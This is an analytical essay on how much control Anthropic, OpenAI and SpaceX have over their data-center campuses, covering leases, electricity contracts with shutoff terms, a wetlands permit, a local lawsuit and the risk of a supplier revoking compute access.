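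In August 2026, TeraWulf sent Kentucky officials an energy plan that sets out each company's role. Its subsidiary Justified DataPower bought the land in February and will spend $3.5 billion to $4 billion on the buildings and permanent infrastructure. Anthropic will fund the servers and related equipment, at a cost of about $10 billion, though this could mean leasing the chips rather than owning them. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1, reconstructed from the record* lists New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana as the locations for the TPUs in an existing $36 billion lease deal, so any leased chips in Kentucky may need a separate deal.

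If Anthropic leases the chips for five years at a time, it will need several generations of them during the 20-year building lease. Each time a chip lease ends, Anthropic could lose the machines, and unless it found replacements in time, it would still owe TeraWulf rent for the empty halls.

TeraWulf plans to employ about 95 people on site, including 40 operators, 16 relief operators and 15 maintenance technicians, but only seven IT technicians. Anthropic might need up to about 95 more. TeraWulf's staff will probably look after the pumps and breakers while Anthropic's employees or contractors run the servers. Anthropic would then do the work Oracle does on OpenAI's servers at Abilene, but with less control over the plant than Oracle has.

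The electricity contract, part of the energy plan, is the weakest point in Anthropic's position. Two cooperatives, Big Rivers and Kenergy, will supply up to 482 megawatts. Their customer is Anthropic's landlord, Justified DataPower, so Anthropic depends on it to pay for the power. Oracle's side avoided this risk at Saline.

Kenergy may cut off the power over a late bill after giving ten days' written notice, half the time DTE must allow at Saline. Under the contract, notices go to Justified DataPower and its lawyers but not to Anthropic. Anthropic's lease may require TeraWulf to pass them on. If it doesn't, Anthropic might have very little time to pay the bill itself or save its work.

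The contract allows an even faster shutoff if unpaid bills exceed the security Justified DataPower must provide, which is twice its highest expected monthly bill. Big Rivers then bills the company daily, and the company must pay by the next business day even if it disputes the sum. If it misses that deadline, Kenergy may cut the power without further notice.

TeraWulf's tax estimates make it possible to work out roughly when this might happen. It expects a 3 percent tax on the campus's electricity to raise about $7 million a year:

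$7 million / 0.03 ≈ $233 million a year, or about $19 million a month

Twice that monthly bill is about $39 million. The campus will pay wholesale market prices, which can jump during a heatwave or winter storm. At an invented price of $1,000 per megawatt-hour, the full 482 megawatts would cost

482 × 24 × $1,000 ≈ $11.6 million a day

If an ordinary month's bill were still outstanding, the debt would pass $39 million in two days. TeraWulf could prevent a shutoff by paying early, and Anthropic could help by stopping some of its computing jobs. The real threshold will probably be higher, because the security is based on the most expensive month, not the average one. But if TeraWulf were short of cash, a storm could bring the campus close to a shutoff within a week without ever interrupting the power supply.

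The utilities can also cut the campus's power in a grid emergency. Big Rivers told the state that the data center would be "first in line" to reduce its use. But under the contract, the utilities must first cut customers who have accepted an interruptible rate, where that would help. At the most severe of MISO's three alert levels, the cooperatives may then curtail the campus before any other customer. Anthropic also pledged in February to reduce power use at times of peak demand, according to IBTimes UK, although it was still working out how to treat capacity in existing data centers that it leases.

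TeraWulf can't easily stop depending on these two utilities, because it needs Big Rivers' consent to build a power plant on the site. It will have emergency generators once it gets an air permit for them. The cooperatives' staff may enter the campus to reach substations and meters, but the contract bars them from the data center.

The electricity contract also has an initial term of 15 years, five years shorter than Anthropic's lease, though it provides for extensions. As of mid-August 2026, the Kentucky Public Service Commission had not yet approved it. A refusal would have left Anthropic leasing a building with no agreed power supply.

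### Project Camellia

OpenAI appears to be planning to own Project Camellia, a 3.2-gigawatt campus in Effingham County, Georgia. Baxtel calls it OpenAI's campus and reports that OpenAI has applied for a federal permit to fill 72 acres of wetlands there.

The application is good evidence that OpenAI controls the project, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI already owns the land. Under the rules of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which issues these permits, an applicant affirms that it has the necessary property rights or will have them. A company with an option to buy can therefore apply. A property company could also end up holding the title, as at Ellendale.

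If OpenAI owns the land and buildings, no landlord can evict it, refuse to renew its lease or sell the campus to a competitor. OpenAI can also choose the company that runs the plant and replace that company if its work is poor. At PORTS-Pike, by contrast, the operator is also the landlord, so OpenAI can't replace the operator without also leaving its landlord.

As owner, OpenAI would be responsible for costs that landlords bear elsewhere. If 80 percent of the 3.2 gigawatts goes to computing equipment, the campus would have 2,560 megawatts of computing capacity. TeraWulf estimates construction costs of at least $9.5 million per megawatt of computing capacity, or at least about $24 billion in total. At Abilene's cost of about $18 million per megawatt, the total would be nearly $47 billion. Neither total includes the chips. OpenAI would almost certainly borrow much of the money, and its lenders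 would want a mortgage. OpenAI could then lose the campus if it missed a loan payment, much as a tenant could lose its lease if it missed rent.

OpenAI would still need a utility. Georgia law generally lets a large new customer choose its electricity supplier only once. OpenAI could therefore bargain hard before it signed, but afterwards it would depend on one company for whatever power it didn't generate itself. It is not clear which utility would serve Camellia or how much of its own power the site would generate.

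The Corps accepted public comments on the wetlands application until 4 November 2026. If the Corps refuses the permit, OpenAI might have to redesign the campus or build less of it. The Corps would have much less influence over a finished campus, because the permit covers filling the wetlands, not operating the servers.

Three residents sued OpenAI and county officials on 6 November under a racketeering law that lets successful plaintiffs claim three times their actual damages. They also want punitive damages. The allegations are unproven, and the lawsuit poses little direct threat to the project because the residents filed it in Effingham County State Court, and state courts in Georgia generally can't issue injunctions. They would normally have to go to the county's superior court to stop construction. The case could still make lenders more cautious or lead county officials to move more slowly.

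The day before the lawsuit, OpenAI published a National Community Compact for future campuses that it owns. Baxtel reports that OpenAI also began calling its data centers "compute campuses". The compact wouldn't automatically apply to PORTS-Pike, because SB Energy will own that campus, but OpenAI has promised to work out a separate compact with people in Ohio. Promises like these can influence what a county approves. They ordinarily become enforceable only when a company puts them in a signed agreement or a permit, and even then a broken promise about jobs or water would more likely lead to a penalty than to a shutdown.

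### Colossus

SpaceX already has more control over Colossus than OpenAI plans to have over its campus in Georgia. No landlord or cloud supplier can interrupt SpaceX's work on its own Grok models there, but the company still needs electricity from the local utility, permits for its gas turbines and new chips from Nvidia.

Anthropic rents capacity there from a single owner, so no separate landlord can evict its supplier. But SpaceX alone could end Anthropic's access, because it controls the buildings, the plant and the servers. It might do so to use the servers for its own competing frontier model, a reason Oracle would not have for taking its chips back from OpenAI at Abilene.

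SpaceX may have less use for some of the machines than Musk's remarks about reclaiming them suggest. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX struggled to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away. Data took too long to travel between them, and Colossus 1 had aging network equipment and a mix of Nvidia chip generations. These are serious problems for a training run spread over several sites, but Anthropic could avoid them by using Colossus 1 on its own or to answer customers' requests. SpaceX's newer sites use uniform chips, so it would have more reason to take back capacity at Colossus II than at Colossus 1.

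*'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November 2026, SpaceX made more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, and Musk had pushed aside internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. A company that needs its rent is a safer supplier, but SpaceX's priorities could change again if Grok improved or investors wanted it to compete harder in AI.

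*Anthropic* (2026), a note from the research firm PitchBook, raised Anthropic's score for "compute independence" from 5 to 8 after SpaceX disclosed the contract, because a known price is easier to analyse than changing market prices. The higher score seems too generous as a measure of control. A predictable price helps Anthropic plan its budget, but according to the same note, a competitor can still end the service on 90 days' notice.

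Chip ownership could add another company to this short chain. UA.News describes the Nvidia chips that Anthropic uses as SpaceX's property, but it is unclear whether SpaceX has moved any of the machines at Colossus into a separate financing company. If it has, that company or its lenders could claim the chips if SpaceX defaulted, even if Anthropic had paid every bill.
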